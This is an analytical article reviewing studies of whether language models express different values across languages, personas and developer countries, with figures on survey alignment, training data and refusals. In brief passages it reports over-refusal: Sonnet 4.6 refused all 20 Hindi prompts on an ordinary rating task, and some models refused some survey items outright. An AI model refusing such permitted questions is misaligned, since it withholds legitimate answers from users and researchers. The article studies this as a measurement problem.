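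The average for language alone also hides a difference between models. On a scale where lower scores mean greater importance, GPT-4o rated religion as far more important in Arabic (1.11) than in Chinese (4.00), while DeepSeek-V3 rated it as more important in Chinese (3.00) than in Arabic (3.50). Egyptians and Chinese people differ enormously on this question, so a researcher who had tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that Arabic prompts bring out Arab values.

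When only the language changed, the item on whether casual sex is justifiable had the highest average correlation, 0.62, but differences in translation may explain this result. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that the official German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which is narrower than the English. Germans answered this version too, so if its wording makes both people and models more disapproving, the translation could produce what looks like a cultural match. English prompts that name a nationality avoid this problem because the wording is the same for every country.

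### The pull of the default

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also correlated a model's answers to all 23 items with each country's average answers. The correlation with the intended country averaged 0.47 when only the prompt's language indicated the country, 0.55 when an English prompt named a nationality, and 0.57 when the two were combined. But when English prompts told the models to answer as an Indian person, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'. Answers to Russian prompts matched Russians' answers less well (0.23) than answers to prompts in the other ten languages did (0.33 on average).

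Whatever the prompt, the models' answers tended to resemble those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Arab prompts moved the answers furthest from this default, but not specifically toward those of Egyptians. When the prompt named the nationality in English, the profile of answers correlated at 0.67 with Iranians, 0.62 with Turks and 0.48 with Egyptians. The Egyptian survey left out four items on sexual morality, so the three figures aren't based on exactly the same questions. The models' answers seem to reflect a general picture of a religious, socially conservative country, which is roughly right for the region but not specific to any one country in it.

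### Tests of newer models

These models are now at least two years old. A March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, in four languages. The models rated topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", with 20 samples for each topic and language.

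Ratings still depended on the language. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable, like those for the anti-discrimination statements in the European test. The two larger models' scores varied more between languages, with average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points compared with 4.2 for both smaller models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly everything a score between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

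Not every shift went towards the speakers' views. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese, although surveys find little acceptance of it in China. The author also cautions that the translations are imperfect, the topics are few, and a single number is a crude summary. The author does not regard the results as proof that the models have a coherent set of values for each language. The question is also ambiguous, since someone can think that religion is both very important to society and bad for it.

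The post's finding that answers change with the language is compatible with the study of Swiss popular votes, in which GPT-5.4's answers hardly ever differed between languages. If a model's support for a proposal fell from 80 to 70 points between languages, its rating would change, but its yes-or-no vote would still be yes. The Swiss study also used only European languages, and its proposals were mostly about policy, not sex or religion.

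Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, provide a larger test with human answers to compare against. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in seven languages and for 13 countries. For each question, the researchers calculated

alignment = d(English answer, people) − d(new answer, people)

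where d is a distance from 0 to 1, the English answer comes from a prompt that names no country, and the new answer comes from the changed prompt. A positive result means that the change brought the model closer to the people in question. All the prompts below were in the language of the country:

| What the prompt added | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
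| Nothing | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from [country]" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from [country]" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language of the question made the answers of three of the four models slightly less like those of the people who speak it. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.137 on average, about half as far as when the prompt asked for a forecast (0.261). The newer models thus repeat the earlier pattern, in which changing the language moves the answers a good deal but brings them little or no closer to those of its speakers.

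Even the best results are modest. Asking for a forecast reduced the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and people's answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the study compares a single answer with the answers of a whole population, and people disagree with each other. The prompts may also have made the forecasts less accurate, because every prompt, including those that asked how someone else would answer, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure.

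The gains came mostly from subjects on which countries are known to differ, above all religion. GPT-5.4 did much worse on trust in institutions. It missed the unusually high trust that people report in China and greatly overestimated trust in India. It also gained very little for Great Britain (0.010), Canada (0.018) and the United States (0.025), where its default answers were already closer to the right ones.

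### Knowing a culture's values and holding them

Naming a country works better than changing the language partly because it specifies which population the model should describe. A question in Spanish could come from someone in Mexico, Argentina, Spain or Texas, and it doesn't ask the model to represent any of them. "How would an Egyptian answer?" identifies a population and asks the model to represent it, and a model trained on a lot of text about Egypt can draw on that text.

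That ability is knowledge. A Dutch sociologist could accurately fill in a questionnaire as the average Egyptian would without becoming more religious. Similarly, a model can answer as an Egyptian that religion is very important and, in the next conversation, answer as a Dutch person that it isn't. If each answer revealed a value that the model held, the model would hold two contradictory values. Wedgwood and colleagues' study supports this interpretation. For three of the four models, the closest match came from prompting the model to make a prediction about someone else, and for Claude this worked as well as role-play.

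Models told to answer as people from other countries still lean towards answers typical of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. This counts against the view that a model has no position apart from the roles it plays, so that its answer as an Egyptian is as much its own as any other. If all roles were equal, a model told to be Indian should not resemble Americans more than Indians. This resemblance is better evidence of an orientation than the role-play itself, but it could also arise because the models have less information about India and default to the countries they have more information about. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure separately how well a model can predict Indians' answers when accuracy is the explicit goal.

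Models' knowledge of national values has gaps and biases. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of other countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found errors even for the Netherlands, one of the countries the models matched best. Asked to pick up to five qualities children should learn at home, 81% of Dutch people include good manners, but the models did so only 17% of the time when the prompt was in Dutch or named a Dutch person. On Hofstede's long-term orientation, China scores 87 and Iran 14, but prompts that combined each country's language with its nationality produced the same average score for both.

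Some answers were caricatures. When asked to answer as a Dutch person, Gemini 1.5 Pro described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama 3.1 sometimes began its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

The same caution applies when only the language changes. A model asked in Arabic may infer that the user is probably an Arab and adjust its answer to suit, again applying its knowledge of a culture. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) objects to a study that interpreted such differences as evidence of a social orientation or a style of thinking, because uneven training data or the structure of the languages could also produce them.

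### Training a model to match countries

If prompts can't bring a model's answers close enough to those of people in a country, developers can train it on that country's survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this in *Aligned but Flattened* with six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, using World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Bolivia and New Zealand. Each prompt was in English and described a person by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The researchers compared the model's answer with a real respondent's.

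They scored alignment as the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it was imitating, and diversity as the average difference between the model's own answers for people from different countries. Training raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but sharply reduced diversity. Before training, diversity was between 17.5 and 31.2, compared with 37.9 among real people. Afterwards it was below 11 in every model. In one version of Gemma 2 it was 0.5, which means the model gave almost the same answers for a Nigerian as for a New Zealander.

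A model can match people better while distinguishing less between them because giving the most common answer every time produces the highest score. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A model that always answers A will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% represents the population more faithfully, but will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The trained models mostly chose the majority answer more often than people do. People used 3.6 different options per question on average, and the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

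The models didn't always give the majority answer, however. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on Zhang and colleagues' own measure, because when more than half of people give the same answer on an ordered scale, always giving that answer earns the highest average similarity. This contradicts their suggestion that the cautious answer is advantageous because it is close to several popular options.

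Although the average rose, training made the match worse for one type of Nigerian respondent in every family of models. In the worst case, a Qwen model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

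## Why the language of the question can change the answer

A model may agree that people have a duty to have children when asked in one language and disagree when asked in another. This can happen for at least five reasons. The model's training text may differ between the languages, and its post-training may have covered one of them better. It may convert the question into an internal form that favours one language, or refuse more often in one of them. The translation may also have changed the question's meaning. Several of these causes can operate at once, and researchers can't tell them apart by comparing only the final answers.

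### Different text in different languages

If models pick up attitudes from text, their answers in each language should lean towards what people have written in that language. This lean should exist before post-training, and models from different developers should share it because they are trained on many of the same web pages.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from politics. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%.

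They then trained Llama 2 13B, an older open model, further on such news. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. NYU CSMaP's *State media control influences large language models*, a summary by a research centre involved in the study, adds that the team also trained the model on other state-controlled news and on general Chinese web text. This helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of training on more Chinese text.

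Finally, the team asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. In a blind comparison, nine annotators rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, and the team acknowledges in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of its studies proves the claim on its own.

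The retraining experiment is direct evidence that text can change a model's answers. But a final round of training on state news alone is a much stronger influence than 1.64% mixed in with other text. State media also repeat a coordinated message, whereas Germans writing about caring for their parents don't coordinate what they say. It is therefore only a plausible guess that the same process explains differences on value statements. The effect of the retraining also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

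*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, wherever their developers were based. The average shift in Portuguese was only about a seventh as large, so most of the Mandarin shift wasn't a general effect of using a language other than English.

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) found a less consistent effect. The study tested seven small open models, each before and after post-training. The models had to judge which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented conflict, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft. Only five of the seven post-trained models favoured China more when asked in Chinese than in English. The scenarios left out topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, where state media would probably have the most influence.

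Their results for the models without post-training fit the text explanation better than the paper's title suggests. All seven models favoured China slightly more when asked in Chinese. The average shift was 0.32 in log-odds. Without two models whose results are doubtful, it was 0.17, which raises the odds of favouring China by about 19%.

The amount of text in a language may matter as well as its content. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to answer as a citizen of a named country, in that country's language. Across 21 pairs of countries and languages, the language's share of the world's websites accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy. This is mainly evidence about what the model knows, because the prompt named the country.

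Some results don't fit the explanation that models pick up different values from the training text in each language. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek was more biased in English than in Chinese on a test about Taiwan, though Chinese training text should produce the opposite. The paper offers deliberate training for foreign audiences as a speculative explanation. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), switching to the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. If the three models learned from similar web text, that text alone can't explain shifts in opposite directions.

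### Uneven post-training

Developers may train models to oppose discrimination in every language but pay little attention to whether adults owe their parents care. That would explain why models' answers about discrimination are uniform across languages while their answers about caring for parents vary. This training may also cover some languages better than others. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, quoted by Kazemi and colleagues, acknowledges that most of the alignment data was in English and that the model's designers worked mostly from a US-centric point of view.

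Post-training data also contain relatively little about culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label 5.6 million pieces of text and found cultural content in 65% of a pretraining collection, 12% of a set of instruction examples, 18% of a set of preference data and under 1% of a set of reasoning problems. The pretraining share is probably lower for a typical model, because this sample included up to 10,000 documents from every language other than English, however rare. Post-training data can contain more cultural content, as in a dataset by a multilingual community of volunteers, where 68% of the examples had some.

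Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tracked a related bias through the stages of training. They asked models questions such as which values shape family life, without specifying a place, and told the model to choose one. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. For the open model OLMo-2-7B, the score was 0.84 before post-training, 0.63 after fine-tuning on example responses and 0.64 at the end of training. Answers from the three other OLMo models also became less evenly spread at the fine-tuning stage, with more about Japan and the United States.

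Other studies have found similar results. *Location Not Found* (2026) found more bias towards the United States after instruction tuning in every model family it tested. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that fine-tuning roughly doubled its measure of total bias in Olmo-3-7B, and that later training stages raised it further, from 35.8% to 51.5%.

But Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the stages only in English, so their results show when a model's default answers become narrower but don't explain why answers differ between languages. Explaining those differences requires comparing languages at each stage, as Bladon and Bent did. Post-training clearly changed the positions of the models they tested. In English, for example, it moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1. But there is no clear evidence that post-training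 made the models' positions depend more on language. The average difference between Chinese and English answers grew from 0.32 to 0.52 across the seven pairs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.66).

The contrast between discrimination and family duty could also come from the training text, if writers in all eight languages Labat and colleagues tested mostly oppose discrimination but disagree about family duty. Models without post-training could help settle this, but they answered too inconsistently to reach the second stage of that study.

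Developers also rely on people to rate responses, and the raters' values may influence the model. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave of the World Values Survey better than earlier waves. It suggests that this is because the raters are people living today. It also mentions the growth of online text as a possible explanation, but it tested neither.

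The same study found that asking in a country's own language improved the match with its people in over 82% of 240 cases, whereas the studies that changed only the language found little or no improvement. These results may not conflict, because in two thirds of the 240 cases the prompt also told the model to answer as a member of that country's population. The models also had to state a percentage for every option, which is closer to estimating public opinion than to giving a position of their own.

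Even a small amount of training can change a stated position. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, took Bielik, a Polish model, and identified the five demographic groups whose answers about the importance of God it reproduced worst. They trained the model on those groups' answers to other survey questions, using fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The mismatch on the question about God fell by 16.8%, but the largest errors moved from American groups to elderly Chinese ones.

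Bielik was answering for groups of people rather than for itself, and the main test was a single question. Still, if so little training can change answers to a question that wasn't in the training data, a small set of examples in one language could plausibly make a model's answers differ between languages.

### A shared or English-like internal form

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Researchers often examine these with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's internal state to see which words it would produce. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that studies of Llama 2 and other models found English in the middle layers even when both the question and the answer were in another language. This could explain why answers in many languages resemble the English ones.

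More recent work suggests that "the model thinks in English" is too simple. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied different methods to the same internal states in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens detected much more English than a method that compares each state with typical states for each language. English was also more prominent in Llama 2 than in models with more multilingual training. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), reports that a shared, language-neutral form develops in the middle layers even when English doesn't dominate the training text.

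A shared form would make answers more alike, so it can't by itself explain why they differ. The difference would have to arise as the model reads the question or as it puts its answer into words. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives some evidence for the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, answers typical of the culture associated with the prompt's language, such as Mexican answers to Spanish questions, became much more common in the later layers. But the study used the same projection as the logit lens, which can miss information in earlier layers that isn't yet in a form the output step can use.

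The reasoning a model writes out before answering is easier to manipulate. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine reasoning models about 1,900 moral dilemmas in English and Chinese, and varied the language of the reasoning separately. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

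Changing the language of the reasoning moved the rate of harsh verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 3.5. These averages use absolute changes, so they show the size of the shifts but not their direction. The prompts told the model to be a native speaker who thinks only in the chosen language, which is close to cultural prompting. Li and colleagues ran a separate control for role-play, and they don't claim to have changed the model's internal computation.

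### Different refusals

Refusals can create a difference between languages even when the model would otherwise answer the same way in both. Suppose that, without refusals, a model would agree with a statement in 60 of 100 runs and disagree in 40, in both English and German. In English it always answers, so its agreement rate is 60%. In German it refuses in half of the runs in which it would have agreed, which leaves 30 agreements and 40 disagreements, so it agrees in 43% of the runs it answers.

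Something similar may have affected Bladon and Bent's clearest example of a language effect. The French company Mistral's model disfavoured France in English but favoured it in French. But in English, the probability that its reply would start with a valid answer was only 9%, compared with 60% in French. The remaining probability was on other openings, which may or may not have led to refusals. The English score is therefore based on a small and possibly unusual part of what the model would have said, and Bladon and Bent advise caution.

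In other cases, refusals can't explain most of the difference between languages. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. The models presented subjects in line with the Chinese state's position in 15.98% of responses to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of responses to English ones. They refused 3.38% of the Chinese prompts and 4.87% of the English ones. Even if every English refusal had been a state-aligned answer instead, the rate of such answers in English would have been only 10.7%.

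### A different question

If translation changes a statement's meaning, it should affect answers to that particular statement rather than to a whole subject, and it should usually push different models in the same direction. Native speakers who checked the World Values Survey's translations for Kazemi and colleagues found several such changes. One English statement says children suffer when a mother works for pay, while the Vietnamese version says they suffer when she spends too much time working. The Hausa translation renders "crime" with a word that means terrorism.

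Researchers can test whether a change in meaning caused the difference by translating the altered statement back into English and giving it to the model. If the model agrees more with the English statement about "too much time" than with the original, and by as much as its Vietnamese answer differs, the translation is enough to explain the gap. Researchers can also use a second, independent translation. If the language itself is the cause, the two Vietnamese versions should get similar answers. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with translations from Google instead of from language models, and the language the model reasoned in still had about twice the effect of the language the dilemma was written in.

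Translation probably doesn't explain all the differences that Labat and colleagues found, because models given the same translations often differed in how their answers changed from one language to another.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Testing the causes together requires an open model whose developer has released its training text and a copy from each stage of training. Researchers would choose perhaps 40 statements, half about discrimination and half about family and work, and ask each one with its negation in English and German. For every copy of the model, they would measure

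gap = P(agree in German) − P(agree in English)

Each statement would have two independent German translations, and each translation would have an English version that keeps any change in meaning. Researchers could set the language of the model's reasoning without mentioning a nationality by using the method in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), which starts the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into that language.

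They would also train four extra copies of the model. One would get additional German text that endorses family duty, and another would get the same amount of neutral German text. They would fine-tune the other two on the same examples about family duty, using only English for one and both English and German for the other.

| Possible cause | Result that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
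| Training text | The gap exists before post-training, and German text endorsing family duty changes it more than neutral text does | Experimental for Chinese politics, conjecture for value statements |
| Post-training | The gap grows between stages, and fine-tuning in both languages leaves a smaller gap than fine-tuning in English only | Good for default positions, conjecture for differences between languages |
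| Internal form | Copying the middle layers' state from a German run into an English one leaves the English answer unchanged, so the gap must arise later | Conjecture as a cause of different values |
| Language of the reasoning | The answer changes with the reasoning while the question stays in one language | Experimental for moral dilemmas in English and Chinese |
| Refusals | The gap could disappear, depending on how the model would have answered the questions it refused | Refusal rates do differ, but their share of the gap is mostly unknown |
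| Translation | The English version of the altered meaning reproduces the German answer | Altered meanings are documented, but their effect on models is mostly unknown |

The extra training is stronger evidence than the comparison between stages. Models without post-training often spread their answers almost evenly over the options, so a small gap at that stage might only mean that the questionnaire did not detect a difference that was already there.

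## Whether models built in different countries state different values

Developers choose much of the training text and control the post-training, so a model built in China might state different values from one built in the United States. Two recent studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions. In December 2025, Haslett, Huang and colleagues found in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that Chinese models, like American ones, answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. In February 2026, Negru and colleagues concluded that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that produced them.

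### Scoring debate statements

Negru and colleagues took their statements from Kialo, a website where people debate claims such as "Governments should push to implement 100% renewable energy". They collected 1,534 debates and kept the 776 with at least three votes from users. They then scored four models on Hofstede's six dimensions:

1. GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B each judged, in English and in Chinese, whether a statement was relevant to a dimension. A statement needed at least four of the eight votes. This left 281 statements, with 116 for individualism but only 24 for long-term orientation.
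2. The same models rated what agreement with each statement would show, from −2 to +2 with no zero, and the researchers took the median. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory scores −2 on individualism, and disagreeing scores +2.
3. The same models then weighed arguments for and against each statement and said whether they agreed. They did this five times in each language, and the most frequent answer counted.
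4. The researchers averaged the scores for each dimension.

The main comparison is between the American models answering in English and the Chinese models answering in Chinese. It uses only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers, with the averages converted to Hofstede's scale of 0 to 100. On all six dimensions, the models broadly followed the human pattern. For instance, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, and their disagreement counted as greater acceptance of unequal power.

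### What happens when only the disagreements count

A statement that both groups answer alike adds nothing to the difference between them. Leaving it out therefore can't reverse the direction of the difference, but it does make the difference look larger:

gap on all statements = (number answered differently / number of all statements) × gap on those answered differently

Suppose there are 60 statements about power distance, each scored +1 or −1, and the Chinese and American groups differ on only six. The Chinese group takes the more hierarchical side on four of these and the American group on two. Over the six statements, the Chinese group averages +0.33 and the American group −0.33, a gap of 0.67. Over all 60, the gap is 0.067. On a scale where −2 becomes 0 and +2 becomes 100, the gap is 17 points over the six statements and less than 2 over all 60.

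The selection also hides what the groups have in common. When one group agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, their scores are exact opposites. If this happened on every selected statement, the two averages would be equally far from 50, on opposite sides, even if both groups had given egalitarian answers to nearly everything else. A score of 50 also means something different for people, because of the constants in Hofstede's formulas. The comparison can therefore show which group leans further in one direction, but not whether either group's score is close to its country's.

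*AdAEM* (2026) automatically generates questions that bring out differences between models, on the grounds that generic questions capture only the safety values that models share.

### The results for all statements

Negru and colleagues also give averages over all the statements for each dimension, without selecting the disagreements:

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 (in English) | Llama 3 (in English) | DeepSeek-R1 (in Chinese) | Qwen 2.5 (in Chinese) |
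|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement and success | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

DeepSeek's scores differ from Chinese people's on three dimensions. Chinese people score high on power distance and achievement, and low on indulgence. DeepSeek scores low on power distance and achievement, and has the highest indulgence score of the four models. On power distance, it is even more egalitarian in Chinese than in English (−0.22). All four models score as egalitarian, individualist and long-term oriented.

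The models don't group by country either. When the differences across the six dimensions are added up, DeepSeek is closest to Llama (0.70) and Qwen is closest to GPT-4.1 (1.51). The two American models, Llama and GPT-4.1, are 2.88 apart, and the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, are 2.39 apart. The same pairs appear when all four models answer in English.

The American and Chinese averages, each taken over two models, still differ in the same direction as the human scores on every dimension except uncertainty avoidance, where they are practically equal. But these differences are smaller than those between models from the same country. On power distance, for example, the national averages are less than 0.08 apart, while the two models from each country are about 0.4 apart. Two models per country are also too few to rule out chance. There are six ways to pick two models out of four, so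 on any one dimension the two Chinese models would have the two highest scores by chance one time in six.

Negru and colleagues suggest that Qwen and DeepSeek may represent different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, because accepting hierarchy would fit Confucian values and rejecting it would fit socialist ones. But both a high and a low score on power distance would then count as Chinese, so no result could contradict this interpretation. They also suggest, more simply, that DeepSeek's developer may have had international users in mind.

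The labels for what each answer meant are another weak point, because they came from the models being tested. Four people checked the labels for 56 of the statements and accepted about 95% of the relevance judgments. But when they scored what agreeing with a statement would show, two of them differed by about 1.2 points on average for power distance, individualism and achievement. The models' scores were closer than that to the four people's median, but those people had American and European backgrounds. No Chinese speaker checked the translations, which came from Google Translate.

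Some labels also seem to measure political opinions as much as cultural values. Agreeing that the UK should stay in the EU if the only alternative is a hard Brexit counts as uncertainty avoidance, but a model's agreement could reflect only a prediction that a hard Brexit would damage trade.

### Twenty models and thousands of people

Haslett and colleagues tested ten models from China, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and ten from the United States, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 items from the World Values Survey. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. For the World Values Survey items, respondents rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable they find acts such as divorce, euthanasia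 and terrorism.

The models answered each questionnaire 20 times in each condition. The researchers compared the models' average answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on the moral questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants on the survey. They first standardised each respondent's ratings, so their measure of similarity, the correlation across items, ignores any tendency to rate everything high or low.

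All 20 models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese participants. On the survey items, the average gap in similarity was 0.30, and it was nearly as large for Chinese models (about 0.29) as for American ones (about 0.32). On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the developer's country made no significant difference. The comparisons with Chinese participants already used Chinese-language answers.

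Changing the prompt made models only slightly more similar to people of a given nationality. On the survey items, similarity rose by an average of 0.042 when the questions were in those people's language and by 0.038 when the prompt assigned the model their nationality. On the moral questionnaire, the gains were 0.017 and 0.014. If the two effects add together, a Chinese model answering the survey in Chinese and in the role of a Chinese national would still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people, by about 0.2.

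The evidence from the moral questionnaire is weaker than it looks, because the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese participants. This can happen if Chinese participants differ more from one another, since any fixed set of answers will then match them less well. All 20 models leaned towards Americans more strongly than the Chinese average did, so this effect doesn't explain the whole result. The survey items don't have this problem, since the average Chinese answers were closer to those of Chinese individuals. But the main survey analysis left out five models, including DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4o, because they always refused some items.

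A few subjects account for much of the gap. Removing the statements about care from the moral questionnaire shrank the gap by about a third. The models and the Americans rated these statements highly, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. On the survey, the questions about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming benefits one isn't entitled to contributed most. Chinese participants were less accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Americans and more accepting of the other two. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, the opposite of the difference between the two populations.

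The study compares models with people from only two countries, so it shows that the models are closer to Americans than to Chinese people, but not that their values are specifically American. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, several of OpenAI's models were closest to countries in northern Europe.

### Other questionnaires

The choice of questions matters even when the cultural theory is the same. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested two DeepSeek models and four OpenAI models with Hofstede's own questionnaire instead of debate statements. It measured the total distance between each model's scores and those of the United States and China across the six dimensions. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under all six combinations of language and assigned nationality. GPT-4.1, an American model, came closest to China, at a distance of 89.25, when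 it answered in Chinese with no assigned nationality. However, the researchers had changed the questions to ask about "the average person", so the answers are partly predictions about other people.

Ma, Tong and colleagues, in *Divergence or Fusion?*, a poster for a workshop at the 2026 conference of the AI association AAAI, left human questionnaires aside. They had 11 Chinese and 9 American models rank 25 values chosen for AI systems, in five groups:

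- Practical values, such as helpfulness and efficiency
- Epistemic values, such as accuracy and logic
- Protective values, such as preventing harm and human rights
- Social values, such as empathy and equity
- Personal values, such as wellbeing and emotional expression

The models consistently ranked protective and epistemic values highest and personal values lowest. No group of values differed significantly between the countries, and when the researchers clustered the models by their rankings, the clusters mixed Chinese and American models. The researchers conclude that training choices rather than culture shape these values.

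The small number of models and the choice of values both made a national difference hard to find. With 11 models in one group and 9 in the other, the difference between the group averages has to be nearly as large as the standard deviation among the models to be statistically significant. Developers everywhere want an accurate and harmless product, so a list that includes accuracy and harm prevention tends to bring out what models have in common. Keeping only the statements on which models disagree has the opposite effect.

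In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) found a difference when he gave DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values. DeepSeek gave lower ratings to items about power and achievement, which Segerer links to collectivist culture. DeepSeek's estimated odds of giving these items a higher rating were about an eighth of what its other ratings would predict, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from a two-hundredth to nine tenths. Segerer had also expected DeepSeek to put more weight on benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare, but it didn't.

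DeepSeek's explanations suggest a different cause. It partly explained its low ratings by writing, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini also wrote that it had no personal desire to impress people, but it chose "a little like me" on the grounds that developers and users judge its performance. The two models may have differed in how they applied a question about people to themselves rather than in how much they valued success.

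### Two studies from 2024

Earlier comparisons found clearer national differences, but in models that are now out of date. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared four Chinese and four American models on nine dimensions from GLOBE, an international survey of culture and leadership. The ratings on the survey's own scale were hard to interpret because one Chinese model, GLM-4, gave high ratings on every dimension. The researchers placed more trust in the models' written answers to workplace dilemmas, which a panel of four models scored from 1 to 7. These scores differed significantly between the American and Chinese models on seven of the nine dimensions.

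Five of the seven differences between the American and Chinese models are in the same direction as the differences between the two populations. The exceptions are assertiveness and loyalty to family and organisation. In the human survey, Americans scored higher than Chinese people on loyalty (5.77 against 5.09), but the American models scored lower than the Chinese ones (4.51 against 5.10). On gender equality, the Chinese models averaged 6.23, much closer to the American models (6.83) than to Chinese people (3.68).

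The scoring may also have affected the results. Karinshak and colleagues weighted the four judges to match human ratings of 144 answers. GPT-4 and Claude received nearly all the weight, and the two Chinese judges almost none. The formula also subtracted 0.37 from the score of every answer in Chinese. This subtraction may be fair if the judges rated Chinese text too highly, but it is larger than the difference between the two groups on either assertiveness or performance orientation.

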